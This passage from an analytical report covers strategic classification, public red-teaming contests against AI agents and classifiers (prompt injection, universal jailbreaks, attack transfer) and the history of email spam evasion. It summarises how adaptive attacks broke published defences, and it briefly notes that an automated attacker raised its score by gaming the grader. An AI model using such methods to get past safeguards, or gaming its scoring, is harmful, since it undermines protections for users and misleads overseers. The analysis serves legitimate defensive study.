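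Operators can also choose partial disclosure. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives subjects a shared belief about which rule is in use and lets the defender truthfully rule out some of the possibilities. In one of its examples, an unqualified person can imitate a qualified one at a cost of 0.75, and acceptance is worth 1. Imitation is worthwhile if the person knows it will work, but not at even odds, when the expected benefit is only 0.5. Partial disclosure can therefore work better than full disclosure or silence, because it can tell qualified people enough to pass while leaving the others too unsure to imitate them. A platform that publishes its forbidden categories but hides its scores and thresholds is disclosing partially in this way. Uncertainty deters fewer people as the cost of imitation falls, however, and at a cost of 0.05 an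 unqualified person would still imitate at even odds.

### Copying, shared lists and pooled queries

In their experiments, Ghalme and colleagues showed every applicant at least one approval and one refusal. People outside a real filter often see only the approvals, because blocked material disappears. They can copy the approved examples but can't locate the threshold from those alone.

*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models people who each see some accepted peers and change just enough to resemble one of them. Their responses depend on which peers they can see as well as on the rule, whereas standard models treat each person's response as independent of everyone else's. The researchers had exams, credit and hiring in mind, where a fair decision-maker should treat similar cases alike. A filter that gives similar videos similar scores can be exploited in the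 same way, as the imitators in the Elsagate affair found. Copying can take more effort than necessary, since the accepted example may lie far above the threshold, but the copier doesn't need to understand why it passed.

Creators also share what they believe about the rules. Taylor Lorenz of the Washington Post, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, reported that TikTok creators had compiled shared documents listing hundreds of words they thought the app's moderation systems penalized. Others kept a running tally of terms that seemed to have held back their videos. Unlike the YouTube word list of 2019, these lists can grow from the chance experiences of people who never agreed on a plan.

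Such lists are unreliable because a video may do badly for being dull rather than for containing a filtered word. A correct entry saves readers from discovering the word through their own failed videos, but a wrong one makes them all avoid a harmless word. Many people who use substitute words are activists, science communicators or ordinary users with nothing harmful to post, so long lists may also be a sign that a filter produces many false positives.

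EFF rejects the platforms' argument that disclosure would help spammers, arguing that a good security system should work even when its attackers understand it. That standard is hard for a classifier with a threshold to meet. As the video example showed, once the operator publishes the threshold, everyone knows exactly how far to move, and the operator can compensate only by asking more of honest users.

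*Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) compared what 1,000 simulated users could achieve alone and by coordinating when an image classifier often mislabelled their pictures. The users wanted correct labels and were not trying to get forbidden material accepted. Working alone, each user queried the classifier repeatedly to find a small adjustment for one picture. When they coordinated, they pooled their queries and derived one adjustment for each type of picture, which everyone could reuse.

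The lone users needed roughly 1.5 million queries in total to get about 82% of the pictures labelled correctly, while the group needed about 14,300. Three to six members, each using a full individual allowance of queries, were enough for the group to match the lone users' accuracy. But the group could not get beyond 83%, even with about 23,000 queries. The lone users reached 97.9% with 2.3 million, because each lone user's adjustment was made for one particular picture.

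An uncoordinated population probably falls somewhere between these cases. Its members don't pool their queries, but they do reuse what worked for others, which the lone users in the experiment never did. The experiment therefore overstates how much better coordinated users would do than a crowd that copies. Its users also got much more feedback than most filters provide, because the classifier returned a probability for every label. The classifier stayed fixed, but in practice a shared method would be easier to stop, because a defender who recognises it can block all its users at once.

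### Where to put a moderation threshold

In the video example, a cluster just above the threshold was a sign of trouble, but *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a platform should want many posts close to the threshold. In the paper's model, users gain attention by following a harmful trend. Each user distorts a sincere opinion to follow it, stopping when the drawbacks of further distortion outweigh the benefits.

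Suppose each post has a harmfulness score, and a user whose sincere opinion scores 5 would exaggerate it to 7 to follow the trend. A filter that blocks everything above 9 does not affect this user. A filter that blocks everything above 6 leads the user to post at 6, closer to the sincere opinion. If the limit is 4, the filter blocks even the sincere opinion, and the user must tone it down or stay silent.

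A limit therefore reduces distortion most when many users have sincere opinions just inside it and would cross it if it were not enforced. Ahmadi and colleagues illustrate this with opinions spread evenly over a disc. As the limit moves from very strict to very lenient, the reduction in distortion rises and then falls, while the share of posts the platform allows keeps rising. They propose choosing the limit that reduces distortion most without blocking more than a set share of users. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable even for simple linear filters, so they offer an approximation.

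Their model assumes that the rule is public and that the platform already knows the trend. It also suits harms that come in degrees. A slightly less inflammatory post is an improvement, but an AI answer that gives just enough help to build a weapon is not much better than one that gives more. Having a crowd near the line is also a drawback when the rule is secret, because a small misunderstanding about where the line is can change the outcome for many people at once.

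### New material, new actors and bans

All these models fix in advance what people can change and the cost function for those changes. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model can add or replace words but can't switch to pictures. Real profit-seekers invent kinds of material that the classifier's designers never thought of measuring, including formats that a cost function fixed in advance can't cover. Dalvi and colleagues listed new features and multiple adversaries among the problems left for later work. The usual theory is even less suited to a specification gap, where the written rule itself is at fault, because it assumes that each item has a correct label and that the defender's task is to recover it.

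The population is usually fixed as well, although the break-even rule implies that it should grow when attempts get cheaper. At a pass rate of 1% and a payoff of $50 per passing item, an attempt that costs $1 loses money on average. At $0.05 per attempt, it is very profitable, so newcomers have a reason to join until the profit disappears. If they compete for a limited amount of advertising money, the payoff would have to fall to $5 before joining stopped being profitable. A test with a fixed group of participants cannot reproduce this growth.

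Most of the models also assume that people who fail lose only the cost of the attempt. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds the chance of being caught multiplied by what the person then loses. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a genuine credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught costs another 2, which includes both the lost loan and a penalty. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of lying is 0.3, so the applicant lies. If the chance rises to 40%, the expected cost is 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead.

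Bans work in a similar way. Suppose each $0.05 attempt also carries a 10% risk of losing an account that costs $20 to replace. The average cost of an attempt rises to $2.05, and the break-even pass rate rises from 0.1% to 4.1%, so a filter that blocks 99% of the items deters people again. If a new account costs only $0.50, the break-even rate is 0.2% and the ban hardly matters. A platform may therefore gain more by making accounts expensive to replace than by improving its classifier a little.

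A person deciding whether to cheat cares only about the product of the chance of detection and the penalty, but the balance between them matters to people who are wrongly accused. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. Because checks make mistakes, total welfare in their model is highest when there is just enough checking to deter cheating, and checking beyond that only adds false accusations.

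## Experiments with in-house testers, automated attacks and public contests

Models of adaptation depend on assumptions about how skilled and inventive people are. Since 2025, AI companies and government institutes have collected evidence on this by paying large groups of strangers to attack AI systems. In-house testers or automated programs have also attacked some of the same or similar targets, so the results can be roughly compared.

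Many of the contests involve agents, AI models that act for a user through tools such as email or a web browser. An attacker can plant instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection. The user is usually the victim here and the attacker in a jailbreak, but in both cases the attacker is searching for an input that gets past a safeguard.

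### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences add protective instructions to the text the model reads, train the model on known attacks, put a separate classifier around the model, or run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. When the attackers adapted to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them.

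Developers had often tested with fixed lists of attacks that worked on older models, or with general-purpose attack programs on small computing budgets. Such testing can be misleading. On GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, a standard attack template never worked, but an automated search succeeded in 75% of the test cases.

That search program proposes several inputs, scores the target's responses and uses the most promising inputs to write the next batch. Uploaders on a video site go through a similar loop, but the program does so by design and records its failures. It could send up to 800 queries per test case. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

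One of the classifiers, PIGuard, resisted attack somewhat better than most defences. With an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it limited the search to a 71% success rate. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a drop few companies would accept in a product.

### A crowd against a single automated run

Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with over 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and they learned at once whether an attack had worked. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Each challenge had a prize for the shortest successful attack, so entrants had a reason to keep working on it after someone had solved it.

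The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All entrants, counted together | 100% |
| Best single entrant | 75% |
| One automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |

The automated search broke 20 of the 29 scenarios, and the best entrant broke about 22. That entrant was one of only three people who attempted all 29, and the search did better than the other two, so individual people were not clearly better than the search. The crowd reached 100% because a scenario counted as broken if any entrant broke it.

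The researchers warn that the comparison with the crowd is unfair, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario independently, while the program had one run with no restart. Its results also vary a lot from run to run. If every new run had an independent 69% chance in each scenario, three runs would have a 97% chance of at least one success, by the formula for N searchers. The real gain would be smaller, because the nine scenarios in which the program failed were probably harder than the rest.

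A fairer comparison would give human and automated attackers the same number of independent starts, the same budget or the same time. The winner could depend on which of these the organisers chose, because a program sends thousands of queries cheaply while a person may think for an hour before sending one. Average human results are also a poor benchmark, since an open contest attracts beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly.

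The contest is good evidence that many different attackers find more than a single attacker does, but much weaker evidence that people find things repeated automated runs would miss.

### Did the entrants really break everything?

The paper's detailed results seem to contradict the figure of 100%. They list success rates per submission for 30 pairings of a model with a defence, and three of these rates are 0.0%. One is for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the MELON defence, and the other two are for GPT-5, at two reasoning settings, with a detector from Protect AI. The rate for GPT-5 was also 0.0% in the same task without the detector, so the GPT-5 results can't be attributed to the detector.

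The paper does not explain these entries. They may result from rounding, since one success in more than 2,000 submissions would appear as 0.0%. The definition of success may also differ, because contest entrants had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's to score, while the paper's main results count only the attacker's task. Or these pairings may not have been among the 29 shared scenarios. Even if all three were failures, the crowd would have broken 26 of the 29, or 90%, still well ahead of the search.

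In 17 of the 30 pairings in the same results, attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3% without a classifier called PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The difference is more likely to have come from different people, or people with more practice, attacking the defended version than from the classifier itself. Success rates from an open contest depend heavily on who takes part, so small differences between them mean little.

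### Attempts, sessions and scenarios

The company Gray Swan hosted a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Entrants attacked agents in 44 simulated jobs, for example by trying to make an agent acting as a medical clerk disclose another patient's records. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, and that over 62,000 attempts succeeded.

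This works out at about 3.4% of attempts. The paper gives an overall rate of 12.7% of user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. If both figures count the same successes, entrants made between three and four attempts per session on average. The paper also gives a rate of 100%, because every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the organisers tested.

A spammer who pays for every attempt needs the success rate per attempt to work out whether the business is profitable. A company that fears a single disastrous leak should look instead at the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded.

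Gray Swan held another contest in late 2025, with 464 entrants and 13 newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. Entrants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The successes were 12.8% of submissions. The rules were stricter than in the earlier contest. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a final reply with no sign of it.

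Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts and in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant, they succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios. So a crowd with money at stake does not always succeed in every scenario within a few weeks.

Still, the 24 scenarios in which Opus never failed are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because each scenario received only about 320 attempts on average. By the rule of three, seeing no successful attacks in 320 independent attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 90 successful attacks.

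For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that entrants were not running out of working attacks. Some of this growth came from repetition, because the researchers removed exact duplicates but kept slightly altered copies. For several models, successes came faster at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that people had found effective methods and were reusing them.

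Attackers who copy each other's successes should produce the same pattern, but in this contest people were mostly reusing their own work. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of them each came from one person. The largest group worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The fifth group came from nine people, who may have started from the same well-known technique. Competitors for a prize have good reason to hide their methods from each other, so there is probably less copying in contests than elsewhere.

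### When an attack works on several models

An attack transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. To measure this, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The sample included 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Transfer in the opposite direction was rare. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

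Most of this asymmetry can be explained by supposing that every attack has a strength, every model has a resistance, and an attack works if its strength is greater. An attack that beats the most resistant model then beats all the others, while one that beats the least resistant model may fail against the rest. The real results don't fit this pattern exactly, because models also have their own particular weaknesses. In the earlier contest, Zou and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to fail against the same attacks, probably because the company had trained them in similar ways.

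Zou and colleagues also replayed their best attacks on two models that were not in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and both proved vulnerable. Most of the 19 models they tested failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 queries per scenario. A single template, with little changed except the request, worked in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Gemini models.

People can practise on a model that is cheap to use or whose provider rarely bans anyone, and then try their best methods on a stricter service. An uncoordinated population can therefore search more widely than any one company can observe. The stricter company sees only the final attempts, and its bans do not make the practice any harder.

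Copied attacks don't work every time, even on the model where they first succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who copies a method with a 50% success rate needs two attempts on average, which is far less work than finding a new one.

### Two trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers by having an invited group, and then the public, look for universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives the figures for the invited group, and Anthropic's website gives those for the public demonstration.

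| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 3–10 February 2025 |
| People | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | For most of the programme, one retry after partial results | Automatic grading |
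| Largest prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The invited group got some harmful information. Nine of its 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. No report matched that model's full detail on more than five questions.

Many of the best reports exploited gaps in the grading system rather than the classifiers. Some entrants, for example, elicited very long answers that earned marks through sheer volume. One of the automated attackers in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues also learned to raise its score in ways that revealed nothing about the defence.

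One report from the invited group looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error. The classifier had worked, but the system kept releasing text for a short while after the classifier flagged it, so the safeguard as a whole still failed to keep the answer from the user.

In the public demonstration, nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, while the other two had methods too specific to qualify. If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that the system withstood every attempt.

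The open crowd did better than the selected group, but the two groups attacked different systems. The bounty prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built a far more lenient version covering chemical weapons, and the public demonstration probably used a system of that kind. The public also got more feedback, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Any of these differences could explain the result.

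Total effort was similar in the two trials, but the average participant spent about 26 hours on the bounty and 11 on the demonstration. The demonstration therefore had more people, each working for less time, as well as a different target. The cash prizes may also have affected the results, since Anthropic announced them on the third day and all the successes came later.

### Later versions, and experts outside the bounty

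Anthropic kept running bounties as it redesigned the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Their version of the older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, including four universal jailbreaks at that level of detail. The final system had one serious failure in 198,000 queries, and it was not universal.

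The rate per query fell by almost three quarters, but these counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and if failures occur independently, there is a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The new system is probably stronger, but this comparison alone isn't enough to show it, partly because Anthropic had also changed half the questions, raised the largest reward and given entrants sample questions to practise on.

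A version between these two gives the best comparison of different groups attacking the same target. Bounty entrants sent 569,000 queries and found five serious failures, none of them universal. A few expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A May 2025 update to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* also invites people to report universal jailbreaks for biological threats that they find on social media and other public sites. Anthropic can then learn of methods already spreading outside its own tests.

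### What software bounties add

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of rewards for flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Each programme cost a little under $600,000 over that period. Outsiders who earned rewards found 28% of the flaws that Chrome's security notices listed as fixed, and 24% of Firefox's. The study concluded that the rewards compared well with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers.

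In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied public bounties on HackerOne, the platform that Anthropic later used. They found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in a given programme. Researchers have different skills and habits of thought, so a newcomer may quickly notice a flaw that others have missed for months. Researchers also had strong incentives to move on to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws remained.

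If the same holds for AI safeguards, recruiting new testers should help more than paying the same ones to continue. A deployed service constantly gets newcomers without recruiting them. The comparison with software is limited, however, because a programmer can often remove a flaw completely, whereas a classifier that has learned to block one input may still allow many similar ones.

### How many hours experts need

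The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long its specialists need to break them. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system. Doing the same with another system, released six months later, took over 7 hours and required a new method.

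This is a roughly 40-fold increase, but it applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. According to AISI, progress has depended mainly on how much work companies put into their safeguards, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

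*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the same team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The subject and the system differed from those in the seven-hour result, so comparing the two times doesn't show whether safeguards improved. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so some of this work may no longer require an expert.

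Seven hours would discourage most people who are merely curious. But if a service has 100 million users and only one in a million has the necessary skill and motivation, 100 people could still do it. The time needed for the first discovery matters even less if the finder publishes the method, since everyone else can then skip the seven hours.

The 183 people in Anthropic's first bounty spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, while AISI's specialists have broken every system they tried. The systems and the criteria for success differed, so these results can't be compared precisely, but they suggest that total hours are a poor measure of how thoroughly people have tested a safeguard unless the developer also says who did the testing.

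### How closely contests resemble real use

NIST, the US standards agency, describes red-teaming competitions as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under adversarial pressure. They resemble a real population of attackers in several important ways. Hundreds or thousands of people with varied backgrounds take part, and they earn money if they succeed. A small in-house team has little of this variety, and a single automated run has even less.

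Time is harder to reproduce, because most contests last between a week and two months, while a safeguard in service may face attacks for years. Repeating the contest helps. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection ran once in late 2025 and five times between January and August 2026. But its organisers planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, so it tests current systems without showing what happens when people work on the same one for a year. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty on agents as companies deploy them, which should make the targets more realistic.

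Organisers also choose the goals. This makes a contest harder for attackers than real life in one respect, because profit-seekers can pursue any goal that makes money. Claude Opus 4.5 never failed in 24 of the 37 scenarios, but an attacker who could make enough money from one of the other 13 would have little need to succeed in those 24. The scenarios also leave out schemes that nobody has thought of yet.

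In other respects, contests make attacks easier. Entrants lose nothing when they fail, whereas attackers on a real service may lose their accounts, and many would give up if a new account were expensive. A company running a real service can also respond during an attack. Anthropic pointed out that it could normally investigate users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and then update the system, but it did neither during the demonstration.

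Anthropic also noted that its automatic grader helped participants more than a real attacker could expect. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can't easily tell whether an answer is correct without trying it. This helps the defender, but not against every kind of abuse. An uploader who wants advertising income, for example, finds out from the next payment whether a video passed the filter.

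A contest normally pays for a discovery once, and the organiser then gets the details and can work on a fix. Outside a contest, the finder can keep using the method, sell it to several buyers or post it for anyone to copy, so it may cause harm many times before the company learns of it. Contest results are poor evidence of this repeated harm because they measure how often entrants succeeded while the organisers were watching.

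## Email spam

Email spammers have faced the same few large filters since the 1990s, far longer than any contest has lasted. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reported that spam had grown from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80%, although only a small fraction of it reached users. A campaign's earnings help explain why people keep sending messages that filters nearly always stop.

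### A campaign measured from the inside

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured the income of a live spam campaign by infiltrating Storm, a network of ordinary computers that criminals had infected and controlled remotely (a botnet). Storm's master servers sent orders through intermediate machines to "workers", which sent the emails. The researchers ran eight of the intermediate machines and changed only the links in the orders that passed through, so that the spam led to their own copy of the spammers' pharmacy site.

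The copied site showed an error at checkout, so nobody paid or entered card details. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale, though some customers might have changed their minds. They considered the experiment ethical because recipients got no extra spam and the site was harmless.

| Pharmacy campaign, 26 days in 2008 | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that workers had orders to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
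| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that their machines handled about 1.5% of Storm, so the whole pharmacy campaign probably took in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. If it had run continuously, it would have made roughly $3.5 million a year, though with only 28 sales, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about $2.3 million to $5.1 million. Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

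The researchers also added test accounts to the mailing lists to measure how much of the spam got past filters. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail and one in 58,000 at Yahoo, while none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, on a slightly lenient setting, let through one in 760.

If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, the campaign would have put only about 24,000 messages in inboxes. Getting 10,522 visits would then have required clicks on 44% of those messages, which is implausible. Most visitors must have had weaker filters or opened messages in their spam folders. The delivery records also suggest that many small mail domains had no effective protection, so a spammer who writes to everyone can reach inboxes without beating the best filter.

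### How one sale in twelve million can pay

By the break-even rule, sending spam is profitable if the average income from a message exceeds the cost of sending it. The campaign took in about $7.86 per million messages. Online pharmacies of this kind paid roughly half of each sale to whoever brought in the customer, which would leave the sender about $3.90 per million.

Hiring someone else to send spam cost a little under $80 per million messages at the time. Kanich and colleagues calculated that, at that price, the campaign would have cost over $25,000 and earned back almost none of it. They concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam on their own account. For someone who already controls a botnet, another million messages cost almost nothing, and the main expense is the work of perhaps two or three good programmers. Advertisers who use paper mail pay at least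 $250,000 to reach a million people, so they need a far higher response rate.

Sending spam was nearly free only for people who owned the means to send it. An amateur who rented the same service would have lost money, which helps explain why professionals sent so much of the spam.

Some spam also benefits the sender without selling anything. In another Storm campaign, the emails offered an electronic postcard to get people to install the botnet's software. Out of 83.7 million messages, 316 led someone to run the harmless program that the researchers had substituted for it. Kanich and colleagues estimated that campaigns like this could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers to Storm each day, and each new computer could send more spam.

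A sender can also make up for a better filter by sending more. If a filter improves from blocking 99% of spam to blocking 99.9%, a spammer must send ten times as many messages to reach the same number of inboxes, which is affordable when each message costs almost nothing. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008. Filters that stopped 99.9% of them would still have let through over 120 million a day.

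Spamming can therefore be profitable even when filters catch nearly all of it. The share of spam in email traffic is also a poor measure of how well filters work, because better filters can cause spammers to send more. The security company Kaspersky put that share at 69.6% in 2013, down 2.5 percentage points from 2012, and noted that advertisers of legitimate goods were moving to other kinds of advertising, which left a higher proportion of criminals among the remaining spammers.

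### Which traits disappeared

Early filters gave each word a weight, and spammers soon learned to avoid suspicious words and add innocent ones. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied adding innocent words, which was then among the most common techniques. Researchers have since used archives of old spam to track hundreds of such techniques over time.

Most of these studies use SpamAssassin, a free filter with a long list of rules. Each rule checks for one trait, such as a subject line in capitals, and adds points to the message's score. The filter usually treats a message as spam if the total reaches 5.

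In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb used such rules to follow 495 traits. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, 48% of the traits died out or nearly did, 13% persisted and 39% followed no simple pattern. When Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007, 51% died out, 31% persisted and 18% were irregular. Pu and Webb had not published their criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own. As a result, the studies agree on little except that about half the traits disappeared.

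In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six versions of the spam filter SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that decoy addresses had collected since 1998. After a version's release, the rules it introduced usually matched fewer and fewer spam traits. The January 2007 version was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

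The researchers also compared how common each trait was before and after SpamAssassin had a rule for it.

| Trait | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid identification code imitating Microsoft Outlook | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Drug names | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer with a temporary type of internet address | 1% | 7% |
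| Forbidden characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |

The three traits that declined were easy to remove, since spammers only had to fix their mailing software or change the subject line. Two of the three that grew were harder to give up. Someone selling drugs has to mention them somehow, and a botnet made of home computers will often have temporary addresses. This explanation fits the examples, but Calais Guerra and colleagues did not test it, and it doesn't explain why forbidden characters became more common.

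Goodman and colleagues report a similar contrast in Hotmail's records. One way of disguising words appeared in 5% of spam in 2003, but it was easy to detect and fell to 0% by 2004, once filters looked for it. Spammers moved to another method that still worked. It could take many forms, some of them hard to detect, and it rose from 7% to 15% of spam over the same period.

A spam trait may decline after a new rule for reasons unrelated to the rule. Developers write rules for traits that are common at the time, and a trait at its peak will usually decline whatever they do. For example, one family of disguises began to decline at the end of 2003, about half a year before SpamAssassin got its rules against it. Other filters may have acted earlier, but the archive alone is not enough to determine this.

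Hotmail's experience is better evidence that spammers adapt. Goodman and colleagues describe techniques that worked well on a broad range of old spam, but spammers adapted within a week of deployment. Testing only on old spam would have made the techniques look much more effective than they proved to be in use.

Spam changes quickly, but that does not necessarily make it harder to filter. Goodman and colleagues ran old and new filters on old and new email and found that the age of the email made no material difference to how well the filters did. They could not tell whether spam was getting harder to catch or spammers were rotating through the same techniques, as the simulated spammers did in the game that Dalvi and colleagues studied.

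### Old methods alongside new ones

Spammers adapted at different times. In 2010, SpamAssassin's newest version recognised the most traits in only about 60% of spam, and older versions recognised more in the rest. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders used old bulk-mail software or still believed that old methods worked. A single well-informed operator would have little reason to keep using an outdated method, so the mixture of old and new methods is evidence of many senders who learned at different speeds.

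Developers delete filter rules that no longer seem useful, and each deletion can let an old spamming method work again. Calais Guerra and colleagues therefore propose combining old filters with new ones.

They also sorted the messages into four groups according to which versions caught them. Developers seemed to write new rules only for a group that made up at least 10% of all spam. The pattern is loose, with just four groups, but it suggests that a method can keep working longer if few people use it. If so, copying a method would shorten the time it works by making it common enough for developers to notice.

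*A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) extended the record with 5.1 million messages from the same archive. Long lists of copied recipients were common from 1999 to 2004 and rare by 2011, possibly because filters had begun to count the recipients. Business news was the leading topic for years, but after 2004 the leading topic changed repeatedly, and software, adult products and medical products each led at some point. By 2013 the leading topic was people's accounts, and many of these messages were fake social network notices. A filter trained to recognise software advertisements would have done little to stop them.

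Wang and colleagues also found that the average number of steps between sender and recipient rose from two in 1998 to almost eight in 2013, perhaps because spammers were hiding their location. This evidence is weaker because spammers can forge some of the routing information and the study had no ordinary email for comparison. All the messages were sent to one collector's decoy addresses, and nobody knows which messages would have passed the filters of the time.

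### What mail providers learn from the traffic

Spammers can open accounts at a large mail provider and send themselves test messages until they learn how to get past its filter. Some also watch these accounts during a campaign and change their methods if the messages stop arriving. This gives them much better feedback than most uploaders get from a video site.

The provider learns from a much larger sample. Microsoft trained its first filter on email that 20 users had labelled by hand, and left it unchanged for many months. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label one message each as spam or legitimate. It could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour. Goodman and colleagues found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on email only a few weeks older. Frequent retraining shortens the patch time, the period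 between when a gap is first used and when it is closed.

Providers also compare incoming messages with known spam. A spammer who finds a message that passes the trained classifier can't send it unchanged to 100 million people, because the provider would detect the identical copies. Each copy has to differ enough to avoid a match and still pass the classifier.

Spammers can disguise text in many ways, so filters also check the sender. The simplest method is a blacklist of internet addresses that have sent spam. Of the 40,864 Storm workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the blacklist that Kanich and colleagues monitored. Most of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive orders, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. At most domains, fewer of a worker's messages got through once it was on the list.

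Blacklists can block an innocent person who inherits a bad IP address or shares one with a spammer. They can also be too slow. Most lists were updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough capacity to send tens of millions of messages before the next update, and then changed address. At least one botnet operator rented out replacement computers for $3 a month each.

Mail companies also introduced ways to check that an email comes from the domain it names. When one such system, SenderID, first appeared, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, by registering new domains and proving that they owned them. The check was still useful because it let filters build a reputation for each domain. This gave senders with long, clean records something to lose and left newly registered domains with no record to rely on.

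### Many messages, few banks

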